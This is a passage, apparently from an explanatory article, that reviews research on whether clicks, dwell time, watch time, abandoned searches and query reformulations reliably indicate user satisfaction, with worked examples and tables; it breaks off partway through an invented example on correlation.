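De Leon-Martinez and colleagues found the same ambiguity in practice. They fitted click models to data from 87 people who had chosen films while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One model, fitted four times from different starting guesses, predicted clicks equally well each time, but the four fits varied widely in how well they matched where people had looked. Accurate click predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has correctly separated examination from attractiveness.

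Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, used the same recordings to test whether people who look at a film are equally likely to click it wherever it appears. The screens resembled Netflix's, with ten rows of films, each showing one genre, and the row order was randomised. In the second column, people who looked at a film in the top row chose it 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent in the sixth row. The third column showed a similar gap, but the differences in the other three visible columns were not statistically significant.

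Kang and colleagues conclude that the model's assumption fails on these screens, and they liken the pattern to trust bias. The design of the task may also have contributed, because each person picked exactly one film per screen. People who looked as far as the sixth row had probably seen more films, so each film they looked at had a smaller chance of being picked. Either way, correcting only for whether people looked would make films in the top row seem more attractive than they were.

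Correcting for position bias also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Different ways of estimating position bias gave broadly similar answers, and correcting for it made click predictions more accurate but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The corrections may have missed other influences on clicks, or searchers may want something different from what experts call relevant.

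### When the content disappoints

Even a perfect correction would recover only attractiveness. Suppose the figures of 0.3 and 0.5 are right, but the result at rank 3 is attractive because of its title, "Fix any tap in two minutes". Suppose also that 80 per cent of the people who open the first result are satisfied, and 40 per cent of those who open the result at rank 3. Out of every 1,000 people who look at each description, the first result then satisfies 240 and the other 200. The order has reversed again, and nobody could calculate the 80 and 40 per cent from the click counts.

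The eye-tracking study contains weak evidence of such disappointment. When students clicked on two results from the same page, judges preferred the later choice 47 per cent of the time when comparing the descriptions and 64 per cent of the time when comparing the pages themselves. The samples are too small to rule out chance, but Joachims and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference: users click on a result because its description is misleadingly promising, then come back and try another. The tap user may have left result 1 after 12 seconds for this reason.

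News offers stronger evidence, because researchers have asked readers about the same story before and after they read it. Lu, Zhang and Ma (2018), in *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, found that the change in a reader's liking for a story was related to the story's quality. In a follow-up by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019), three experts sorted stories from a Chinese news app into high and low quality. The researchers arranged the stories in lists of fifteen, with both kinds spread evenly over the positions, and gave each of 32 readers four lists. Each time readers clicked a story, they rated how much they expected to like it before it opened, then rated it again after reading it.

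Readers clicked on 36.3 per cent of the low-quality stories and 31.4 per cent of the high-quality ones. The table shows how much readers liked the stories on average, before and after reading them, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reader's interest in the topic | Low-quality, before | Low-quality, after | High-quality, before | High-quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.61 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.60 |
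| Middle | 3.47 | 2.83 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Highest | 3.49 | 2.99 | 3.90 | 3.81 |

After reading the low-quality stories, people liked them about half a point less than they had expected to, while they liked the high-quality stories about as much as expected. Readers' own ratings of the quality of each story's content correlated at 0.33 with how much they had expected to like the story and at 0.82 with how much they liked it afterwards. When they clicked, readers evidently had little idea of the quality that would largely determine their opinion.

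Headlines probably explain part of the extra clicks. A separate group of assessors rated how strongly each title tempted people to click, and the low-quality stories averaged 2.16 out of 4, compared with 1.61 for the others. Part of this difference comes from how the stories were labelled, because the experts counted exaggerated or misleading headlines as a sign of low quality.

The gap in clicks was small in the laboratory but larger in a week of the app's own logs from October 2017, where users clicked on low-quality stories 15.4 per cent of the time and high-quality ones 8.4 per cent. The app had decided who saw each story and where it appeared, so headlines may not account for the whole difference. The laboratory lists did not have this problem, and the researchers had balanced the positions of the stories in them. Ranking those stories by clicks would still have favoured the ones that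 readers ended up liking less, and correcting for position would not have helped.

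## What the time spent on a page or video shows

A reader clicks on a story before reading it, but can leave early if it disappoints. Dwell time can therefore reflect what the content was like, unlike a click. In the tap session, the user seems to have rejected result 1 after 12 seconds and spent 95 seconds reading result 3.

### Three clocks for one visit

The measured length of a visit can differ greatly depending on whether the search engine or the browser records it. Server-side dwell time, recorded by the search engine, runs until the user's next click or query there. Client-side dwell time, recorded by the browser, stops when the user leaves the page. In *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) give the example of a search for "Garfield" in which the same visit has a server-side dwell time of 145 seconds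 and a client-side dwell time of 40 seconds.

The user might have spent the other 105 seconds on a linked page about Garfield or on email. To separate these cases, the researchers define trail dwell time, which adds the time spent on pages the user reached by following links from the result. If the user spent 60 seconds on a linked page and then 45 seconds on email, the trail dwell time would be 100 seconds. None of the three measures can show whether the user has walked away from an open page.

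Kim and colleagues compared the three on clicks from people who had agreed to share their browsing through a Bing toolbar. Assessors read the query, the queries before and after it, and the clicked page, then judged how satisfied the user had been. Unlike the assessors in Liu's study, they could not see the dwell times. They judged 82.8 per cent of the clicks satisfied. The researchers discarded satisfied clicks at random until there were as many dissatisfied clicks as satisfied ones, so that guessing would be right half the time. They then trained software to tell the two apart using the remaining 3,204 clicks.

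| Clock | Average for satisfied clicks | Average for dissatisfied clicks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side | 265 seconds | 179 seconds | 56.8% |
| Client-side | 72 seconds | 68 seconds | 50.9% |
| Trail | 287 seconds | 155 seconds | 60.1% |
| All three together | – | – | 67.2% |

Client-side time, the most exact measure of time on the clicked page, predicted satisfaction no better than guessing. Users leave many useful results quickly because they have found the right link there. Server-side time includes what they read next, along with any time spent on email, and Kim and colleagues think this is why it did better. Client-side time did identify 77 per cent of the dissatisfied clicks, the highest share of the three measures, but only because the software classified most clicks as dissatisfied, including 75 per cent of the satisfied ones. It was useful when combined with trail time,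 which raised the accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

Poor instruments add to the problem. In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, Kelly and Belkin (2004) had two timings for each of 2,776 documents, one from software on the user's laptop and one from a proxy server that relayed the page requests. The two timings should have been close, but they were almost uncorrelated (0.013), and the researchers discarded the proxy timings. Researchers with only the proxy's log could not have noticed the fault.

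### Where the thirty-second rule came from

Researchers usually credit Fox and colleagues (2005) with the rule that a visit of thirty seconds or more means a satisfied click. According to a second 2014 paper by Kim's team, *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Fox and colleagues used a browser plug-in to ask searchers for satisfaction ratings during their searches. They then modelled those ratings from the searchers' behaviour, including clicks, dwell times and how sessions ended, and found that the ratings and behaviour were strongly related.

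That study had a better measure of satisfaction than most later work because the ratings came from the searchers themselves. But its models combined several signals, whereas the rule uses only one and reduces it to a yes or no. Under the rule, a 35-second visit counts as satisfied whether the searcher then stops or tries the same search again, and a 29-second visit counts as unsatisfied even if the searcher had repaired the tap by the end of it.

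Papers differ on whom to credit for the thirty-second marker. *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (2016) attributes it to White and Drucker (2007), but also gives a reason to doubt that anything changes at thirty seconds. Users in its data spent an average of 35.3 seconds on a clicked document before returning to the results, so the cut-off is close to the length of an average visit. The researchers also measured how similar the words people added to their next query were to the documents they had just opened. If thirty seconds marked the point at which people had taken in something useful, the similarity might be expected to jump there. It rose slightly with dwell time, but too erratically for the researchers to draw a conclusion, and the thirty-second mark did not stand out, and they dropped dwell time from their method.

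Cut-offs differ between products. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020), a study of a news application, cites work by Lu et al. in which treating visits longer than 52 seconds as a sign of liking improved estimates of readers' preferences. It also cites Liu et al., who tried to find a threshold for useful documents. Their best precision was 61.9 per cent, meaning that about two in five of the documents the method called useful were not.

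The rule has survived partly because an operator can apply it to every click in a timestamped log, without a survey or any knowledge of the page. *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* applies it to Bing searches by programmers, citing Fox and colleagues. A general cut-off is hard to use well for technical documentation, since a programmer may need ten seconds to copy a command and several minutes to work out why it failed.

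### When reading time did not indicate relevance

The idea that people spend longer on what they like came largely from studies of news, in which readers spent more time on articles they rated as interesting. Kelly and Belkin tried to reproduce this result in search. For *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction* (2001), they analysed the records of six people who had each carried out six searches on assigned topics and were told to save documents that covered different aspects of each topic. The participants opened 561 documents and saved 240. They spent an average of 27.6 seconds on the documents they saved and 25.6 seconds on the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For both saved and unsaved documents, the most common visit lasted about ten seconds.

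The set-up may have hidden a difference. Participants worked under time pressure on assigned topics, and the timing stopped when they saved a document, so someone who recognised a good document at once would have recorded a short visit. However, a shopper who quickly finds the right washer would also record a short visit.

The 2004 study used participants' own tasks instead of artificial ones. Seven doctoral students received laptops that logged what they did online for fourteen weeks. Each week they matched pages they had viewed to tasks they had named themselves, such as "shopping" or "writing dissertation". They then rated how useful each page's content had been for that task on a seven-point scale, and over the study they rated more than 4,800 pages.

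In Kelly and Belkin's study of seven students, the time a page stayed open was significantly related to its usefulness for only one student. For five of them, it differed significantly from task to task. One student kept pages open longer when reading news than when shopping, and another kept them open longer when reading news than when looking for a job. One student had consistently long visits and another had consistently short ones, whatever they thought of the pages. Kelly and Belkin concluded that the time a page stays open was likely to fail, on its own, as a measure of what people prefer.

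Most viewing times in the study were under ten seconds, although the students' average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.1 out of 7. A thirty-second rule would have rejected many pages that the students found useful.

### How both findings can hold

Dwell time can predict satisfaction within each kind of task yet fail to predict it when the tasks are pooled. In this invented example, a person views 100 pages while shopping and 100 while reading news, with the times below.

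| | Useful pages | Average time | Useless pages | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 80 | 10 seconds | 20 | 4 seconds |
| News | 20 | 60 seconds | 80 | 24 seconds |
| All pages | 100 | 20 seconds | 100 | 20 seconds |

In both tasks, the person spends two and a half times as long on useful pages as on useless ones. Yet when the tasks are combined, the average time is the same for useful and useless pages, because most of the useful pages belong to the quick task. An analyst would therefore need to know the task to learn anything from the average times.

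Kelly and Belkin looked for a pattern of this kind and did not find one. But they had split each student's pages by up to 33 tasks and seven ratings, which left many combinations with fewer than five pages or none. A real relationship could easily go unnoticed in so little data. The material also differed between the two studies. Fox and colleagues studied searches, in which people click on a result to meet a need they have just typed in, while the students' logs covered their browsing more widely. Averaging over many searchers can also reveal a tendency too weak to show up in seven individuals.

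Better evidence that task matters comes from a second analysis of the students' logs. White and Kelly (2006), in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information on Implicit Feedback Performance*, built a system that treated a page as relevant if the student had viewed it for at least a certain time, then added words from that page to the student's query and searched again. They set the required time in four ways, each based on median viewing times:

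- One threshold for everybody was 11 seconds.
- Thresholds by person ranged from 4 to 49 seconds.
- Thresholds by task ranged from 4 seconds for jobs and funding to 29 seconds for teaching.
- Thresholds by both gave each person a separate figure for each kind of task.

The researchers scored each version on how near the top of the new results it placed pages the student had rated highly. After the system had learned from 20 pages, using a separate threshold for each task scored 20 per cent higher than using a single threshold. Using one for each person scored 26 per cent lower, and using one for each combination of task and person scored 8 per cent lower. These percentages are rough because the averages covered only 11 to 14 searches by that stage. However, the effects of task and person were statistically significant from the tenth page onwards.

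Tailoring the threshold to a person can do harm even though people differ so much. White and Kelly suggest that people doing the same kind of task behave more alike than one person does across different tasks. A threshold for one student averages over quick shopping and slow research, so it fits neither. Hobbies were the exception, as the students' viewing times were less alike. The result may also depend on how much data there is for each person. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* used the logs of a large commercial search engine to confirm that searchers differ in how they behave when satisfied, and trained separate models for individuals and for groups of similar searchers. Its models also used more than a single time threshold.

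### Comparing two curves instead of using one cut-off

An operator rarely knows a user's task, but it knows the query and the page. In *Modeling Dwell Time*, Kim and colleagues used these to replace the single threshold with a test of whether a visit's length is more typical of satisfied or dissatisfied users on that kind of page.

The 91,000 clicks from a search engine's logs were far too many for assessors to label, so the researchers labelled a click dissatisfied if the user then rephrased the query, and satisfied otherwise. Software then grouped the clicks by query topic, query type, page topic and the page's reading difficulty on a twelve-point scale based on American school grades. One group, for instance, contained clicks from business queries to pages at the hardest reading level.

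Within each group, the researchers fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks. They used the gamma distribution, which often describes waiting times well:

p(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)

In this formula, t is the dwell time in seconds, and p(t) is the height of the curve at that time. The shape k determines whether the curve falls from the start or rises to a peak first, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. The average dwell time is k × θ. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1, and its own value is 1 when k is 1 or 2. The researchers kept the 213 groups in which both curves fitted acceptably.

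Many new clicks will not belong to any of these groups. For those clicks, another model estimates k and θ from the page's length, topic, reading difficulty and layout. The system then finds the height of each curve at the observed dwell time. The ratio of the two heights shows which explanation fits the dwell time better, and by how much.

Take a visit of 40 seconds to two pages, with invented curves.

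| | Short, easy page | Long, technical page |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | k = 2, θ = 20, average 40 seconds | k = 2, θ = 100, average 200 seconds |
| Dissatisfied users | k = 1, θ = 15, average 15 seconds | k = 2, θ = 30, average 60 seconds |
| Height of satisfied curve at 40 seconds | 0.0135 | 0.0027 |
| Height of dissatisfied curve at 40 seconds | 0.0046 | 0.0117 |
| What 40 seconds favours | Satisfaction, by 2.9 to 1 | Dissatisfaction, by 4.4 to 1 |

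A user who leaves the easy page after 40 seconds has had time to read everything, and most disappointed users have left by then. Satisfied users of the technical page are usually still reading at 40 seconds, so someone who leaves then has probably given up. The thirty-second rule would count both users as satisfied.

The probability that the click was satisfied depends on both this ratio and how common satisfaction is. If half of all clicks on the technical page are satisfied, the chance that this one was is about 19 per cent. If 82.8 per cent are satisfied, as the assessors judged for clicks in general, the chance is about 52 per cent. In the second case, satisfaction is still slightly more likely than not because most clicks are satisfied, even though 40 seconds is strong evidence against it.

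The rule failed in both directions on clicks from the study. One user spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, but the assessors judged the user dissatisfied with it. Another, who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan, spent only 19 seconds on an easy page and was judged satisfied.

The fitted curves look rather different from the invented ones. Satisfaction became the more likely explanation only after about 160 seconds on easy pages, about 175 on moderately difficult ones, and more than 200 on the hardest. These times are much longer than thirty seconds, but they are not reading times. Kim and colleagues used server-side dwell time, which runs until the user returns to the search engine, and a satisfied user may not return for several minutes. Their method of spotting rephrased queries also used the time between queries, so the labels were not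 fully independent of the dwell times. For both reasons, the rise in the three figures with page difficulty is more informative than their size.

### How much the curves helped

To test the method, the researchers used 3,204 clicks that assessors had labelled, again with equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied ones.

| Information given to the software | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time in seconds | 56.8% |
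| Dwell time and the fitted curves | 70.0% |
| Query and page characteristics, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Query and page characteristics, with dwell time in seconds | 74.2% |
| Query and page characteristics, with the fitted curves | 80.9% |

The curves added 13 percentage points to the 56.8 per cent achieved with dwell time alone. The researchers did not test the thirty-second rule separately, but it would probably have done little better than dwell time alone, because software given the number of seconds can already use whatever cut-offs suit the data.

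In the third row, what the user had searched for and the kind of page they had opened predicted the assessors' verdict better than dwell time did, even with the curves. Adding the raw seconds made no significant difference. Adding the curves raised accuracy by about seven points, but part of that gain may have come from page length and layout rather than dwell time, because the model that estimates the curves uses those features and the software in the third and fourth rows did not have them.

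Another limitation is that the labels came from assessors rather than users. The assessors saw the query and the page, so characteristics of the query and page may predict an assessor's opinion better than they would predict the user's. The data can't settle this because, unlike the searchers in Fox and colleagues' study, the people who made these 3,204 clicks were never asked whether they were satisfied. The 2026 method for searches with AI overviews also does not rely on dwell time alone.

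### Watch time and the length of a video

Watch time, the video equivalent of dwell time, is how long a person spends playing a video. It has the same ambiguities, and autoplay adds another, since a video can keep playing after the viewer has left the room. Watch time also depends heavily on the video's length. A person can't spend three minutes on a one-minute video without replaying it, so a recommender that ranks videos by minutes watched will favour long ones regardless of quality.

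Dividing watch time by the length of the video favours short videos instead, because finishing a one-minute video takes much less commitment than finishing a ten-minute one. An alternative is to compare each view only with views of videos of about the same length, much as an operator can compare a search result's clicks with the average for its rank. The operator sorts videos into bands by length and scores each view by the share of other views in its band that were shorter.

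Suppose someone watches three videos about dripping taps.

| Video | Length | Watched | Share of video watched | Views of similar videos it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tip | 1 minute | 45 seconds | 75% | 40% |
| Full tutorial | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 30% | 70% |
| Plumber's vlog | 10 minutes | 90 seconds | 15% | 30% |

The tutorial comes first and the tip last by raw watch time, but the tip comes first by the share watched. Comparing videos within each length band puts the tutorial first, the tip second and the vlog last. The tutorial's rank then reflects that it held someone longer than most ten-minute videos do, and the vlog no longer ranks higher simply because it has more minutes available.

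This correction works only if length is unrelated to satisfaction. If people do get more from ten-minute tutorials than from one-minute tips, scoring each band separately will hide the difference, because every band has the same average score by construction. A viewer who hears the washer size after 40 seconds of the tutorial and leaves to fix the tap will also still get a low score, because 40 seconds is short compared with other views of ten-minute videos.

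To find out whether the corrected figure is closer to satisfaction, the operator would have to survey viewers about particular videos and check whether raw watch time or the score within the band predicts their answers better. Kuaishou's 2026 experiment with survey answers came close to this test. Reported satisfaction and watch time rose together, but the experiment changed the recommendations rather than comparing ways of measuring watch time. Kuaishou's question box would also not suit the comparison well, because it misses the shortest views.

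## Leaving without a click and searching again

Clicks and dwell time both depend on the user opening a result, but many searches end without a click. Search companies long counted these searches as failures, which Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued was a mistake in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, because a results page can answer a question by itself. Suppose a user searches for "kitchen tap leaking", reads "turn off the water and replace the washer" on the results page, and goes to fix the tap. The log would contain one query and no clicks, just as it would if the user had seen ten useless results and given up.

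An abandonment is good if the results page meets the user's need without a click or another query, and bad if the user leaves the page because the results are poor. Abualsaud adds in *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search* that users who leave because of poor results often reword the query and try again. Studies differ on whether to count a query as abandoned when another query follows it. Li, Huffman and Tokuda at Google counted a query only if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. Later studies at Microsoft count any query without a click, even if the user searches again seconds later, so their samples contain more queries that obviously failed.

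### How often the page could have answered

The Google researchers sampled abandoned queries from one week in autumn 2008 and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. The table shows the share they judged "yes" or "maybe".

| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits because they include queries such as "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for which Google's page did not give the fare. When the researchers checked the actual pages, they thought Google had clearly or possibly answered 70 per cent of the answerable phone queries and 56 per cent of those from computers. They suggest that phone users asked simpler questions and avoided opening pages because doing so was slow and awkward on the phones of the time.

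Li and colleagues had to guess what each person wanted, and they describe a case in which they would have guessed wrong. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched on his phone for "iupui", the name of one of the teams. They would have classed this as a search for the university's website, which a results page alone could not satisfy. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, so he read the name on the results page and put the phone away.

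For *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), Diriye, White and colleagues asked searchers why they had abandoned their queries, both at the time and in a later survey. They reported that one abandonment in five was unrelated to satisfaction. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) mentions interruptions and aimless searching as possible reasons. A system that could always tell whether the page contained the answer would therefore still misclassify some of these searches.

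### Swipes and reading time on phones

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues tried to separate good from bad abandonment by how people handled their phones. They asked 60 people to look up five simple facts, such as the score of a recent game, and to give each task a satisfaction rating out of five.

The researchers needed a label for each query, but the ratings covered whole tasks. If a user rated a task four or five, they labelled the last query satisfied and all the earlier ones dissatisfied. If the rating was lower, they labelled every query dissatisfied. This gave them 461 abandoned queries, of which 148 were labelled satisfied. The rule also labelled any query followed by another in the same task dissatisfied, which helps explain why rewording correlated with the labels more strongly than any other feature (−0.35).

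For a second dataset, paid judges labelled 3,489 abandoned queries from the logs of a digital assistant. They saw a screenshot of the results and the queries before and after, but not how the user had touched the screen.

The software recorded swipes and which parts of the page were visible. It estimated how long the user had spent reading an answer by adding up, for each view of the screen:

seconds the view lasted × share of the screen the answer filled

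If an answer fills half the screen for six seconds and then a quarter of the screen for four seconds, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 seconds. In both datasets, satisfied users tended to spend longer on answers relative to the answers' size, while dissatisfied users swiped more and brought more of the ordinary results into view. These correlations were weak. Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either dataset, perhaps because it includes both time spent reading an answer and time spent looking for one.

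| Method | Accuracy, laboratory | Accuracy, judged logs |
|---|---|---|
| Count every abandoned query as dissatisfied | 68% | 55% |
| Count it as satisfied unless the user reworded it | 61% | 53% |
| Software using the query and session | 73% | 64% |
| Software using gestures | 70% | 64% |
| Software using both | 75% | 68% |

The first method treats every abandoned query as dissatisfied, so it never detects a good abandonment. It scores 68 per cent in the laboratory because 68 per cent of the abandoned queries there were labelled dissatisfied. The software in the last row recognised 78 per cent of the satisfied queries and 74 per cent of the dissatisfied ones. Adding gestures to the query and session data raised the score by only two to four percentage points. The gain on the judged logs is more convincing because the judges could not have based their labels on gestures they had not seen.

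### More searches without clicks

AI overviews have made searches without a click more common. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one. Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. The gaps remained after the researchers allowed for such differences, but the data were observational and could not establish the cause.

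Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen tested the effect of the overviews in an experiment that began in January 2026. According to the news site PPC Land, a browser extension randomly determined whether people saw them. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8 per cent and searches without a click rose by 34.5 per cent. Satisfaction did not increase, according to MediaCat, another news site. An operator that counted the additional searches without clicks as good abandonments would have recorded an improvement in satisfaction that the experiment did not find.

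Microsoft's newest method still relies on outside judges. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), judges watched video recordings of whole sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They judged 53.2 per cent of 1,895 abandoned queries successful and 6.5 per cent of 5,009 clicked queries unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these are not the rates for ordinary searches.

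The researchers then trained software to reproduce the judges' decisions without the videos. It tends to count an abandoned query as a success if the user spent some time on the results page, looked at little of it, did not scroll down immediately and did not reword the query in a way that suggested difficulty. Its accuracy, averaged over successful and unsuccessful queries, was 68 per cent. Microsoft's earlier rule scored 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The 2016 software also averages 68 per cent on the judged logs by the same measure. The two samples are too different for a strict comparison, but good abandonment is evidently still hard to detect.

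### What the next query adds

If the user searches again, the new query can show what was wrong with the first results. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes a user who searched for "greenfield, mn accident", opened a result and stayed for 36 seconds. The thirty-second rule would count that click as satisfied, but the user then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The page they had opened was about an accident in 2010, and they were probably looking for one that had happened the day before.

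The researchers define reformulation as submitting a query that modifies the previous one in the hope of better results. Both queries must serve the same need, but their wording alone may not show whether they do.

| Change | Example | What it suggests about the first results |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | "la map", then "Louisiana map" | The search engine may have shown Los Angeles |
| Narrowing | "chiropractor", then "chiropractor pittsburgh" | They were too general, perhaps because the query was |
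| Moving to a new question | "weather in new york city", then "hotels in new york city" | Little, and the user may have been satisfied |

The last pair shares four words out of five, so word-counting software would wrongly classify it as a reformulation. Hassan, Shi and colleagues therefore treated "new york city" as a single unit, so that the pair shares one unit out of two. A simple rule that required enough shared words and a gap of no more than five minutes agreed with human judges 77 per cent of the time. Their full software, which also compared meanings and search results, agreed 87 per cent of the time.

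They then used roughly 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine to predict whether the user had been satisfied with the first query in each pair. At least three judges had examined each pair.

| Evidence that the first query succeeded | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any click | 38.9% |
| A click lasting at least 30 seconds | 56.1% |
| A click lasting at least 50 seconds | 60.6% |
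| No reformulation | 79.2% |
| Software combining clicks and reformulation | 84.2% |

The published error rates imply that about 60 per cent of the first queries left the user unsatisfied, so the thirty-second rule did slightly worse than calling every query a failure. But the sample was unfavourable to clicks because it contained only queries that the user followed with another, which excluded any successful click that ended the search. This method needs a next query for comparison, and about a third of all queries have none.

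The judges had also seen the next query, so their labels may partly reflect the same assumption that rewording means dissatisfaction.

Reformulation was also much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than its absence was of satisfaction. The judges had called the first query unsatisfied in 98 per cent of cases where the software detected a reformulation, but satisfied in only 65 per cent of cases where it detected none, since some unsatisfied people give up or turn to something else.

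Searchers' own ratings show a weaker link between searching again and dissatisfaction over whole tasks. Hassan, Shi and colleagues used ratings from a 2011 paper by Hassan (who also publishes as Awadallah), Song and He, which covered 7,628 tasks by 218 people. Searchers were satisfied with 90 per cent of the tasks that took one query, 81 per cent of those that took two and 71 per cent of those that took five.

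Query wording helped to separate successful tasks from unsuccessful ones. People tended to keep trying similar words in unsuccessful tasks, while in successful ones the last two queries differed more, often because the user had picked up a new term from a page. For example, someone might learn from result 3 that their tap has a ceramic cartridge and then search for that part.

### The Bing bug

If a company judges its search engine by the number of queries people make, a change that worsens the results can look like an improvement. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search more often to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the ordinary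 results had become less relevant by comparison.

Both figures mattered to Bing's executives, whose long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

Their remedy was to split the number of queries into two parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

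If people arrive with the same tasks, a better search engine should let them finish with fewer queries per session. Satisfied people should also come back more often, which would raise sessions per user. The researchers made sessions per user a key part of the measure Bing used to judge its experiments. The paper doesn't split the bug's effect between these two measures, but invented figures show how the split could work.

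| | Normal version | Version with the bug | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.8 | −2% |
| Queries per session | 2 | 2.25 | +12.5% |
| Queries per user | 20 | 22.05 | +10% |

The total goes up even though people return less often and work harder each time. Bing cannot use the number of users in the same way, because an A/B test fixes the number of people in each group by design.

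### What counting sessions can miss

Fewer queries per session may mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up sooner. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want the number to fall only if users still complete their tasks. The operator needs a separate measure of success to check that.

Sessions are also a poor substitute for tasks. If the tap starts dripping again an hour after the repair and the user searches for another solution, the log records a second session, which counts as a sign of loyalty even though the repair failed. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way of identifying them.

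A return visit may not reflect a choice between search engines either, since people also return out of habit or because their browser always opens the same engine. Clicks on ordinary results fell by about 40 per cent in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but the two report in ProMarket that people searched as often as before. The overviews may have made no difference to satisfaction, or two weeks per participant may have been too short for people to change their habits.

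Small changes in sessions per user are hard to detect, and running a test for longer may not help. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change depends roughly on this ratio:

coefficient of variation ÷ √(number of users)

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation, a measure of how much users differ, divided by the mean. A longer test includes more users, but it also widens the gap between frequent and occasional visitors, which raises the coefficient of variation. In Bing's data the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the ratio changed by less than 10 per cent over 31 days. To get a more precise answer, Bing had to put more users into the test each day.

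Earlier experiments can also affect the result. After one 47-day test, the difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. Three months after a bug gave people a very bad experience, their behaviour had still not fully returned to normal, which supports the idea that bad experiences drive people away. A company that reuses the same groups of users may therefore blame a new feature for the effects of an old bug, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend assigning users to new groups for each experiment.

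Microsoft has since added a faster measure, which averages the predicted success of the queries in each session. Hwang and colleagues compared it with sessions per user in twelve experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one, and in the other four the new measure did not change significantly. They agreed in six of the seven experiments that tested ranking or presentation, but in only one of the five that tested other changes.

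Across about 4,000 other experiments, the new measure changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. That lets Microsoft reach decisions sooner and with fewer users, but a measure can be sensitive to something other than satisfaction. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between the new measure and sessions per user does not prove that either one measures satisfaction. Microsoft uses the new measure alongside its older ones. In one ranking experiment, clicks rose while predicted good abandonments fell, leaving no significant change in overall success. The new ranking would have looked like a clear improvement from clicks alone, but the team investigated further before deciding whether to release it.

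## How a behavioural measure is tested against satisfaction

Two behavioural measures can agree and both be wrong about satisfaction, so researchers have to test a measure against something else. The easiest test is to compare it with users' ratings of the same visits. A stronger test is to change the product and check whether the measure moves in the direction it should if it tracks satisfaction. Companies need the stronger test because they use these measures mainly to decide which changes to keep.

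### Agreement with ratings

If the measure is a number, such as dwell time, researchers usually report its correlation with the ratings. If it sorts visits into satisfied and dissatisfied, as the thirty-second rule does, they report precision and recall. Precision is the share of visits labelled satisfied that really were. Recall is the share of satisfied visits that received that label. The F1 score combines the two:

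F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When most clicks are satisfied, precision, recall and F1 can all be high for a measure that contains no information about satisfaction. In Kim and colleagues' data, 82.8 per cent of clicks are satisfied, so software that labels every click satisfied has a precision of 82.8 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 0.91. Researchers can avoid being misled by testing on equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, as Kim and colleagues did, or by also reporting recall for dissatisfied clicks, which would be zero for this software.

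A high correlation can also mislead because it may reflect differences between people rather than between pages. In this invented example, two people each rate four pages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's dwell time | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 80 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Ana's rating | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben's dwell time | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
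| Ben's rating | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

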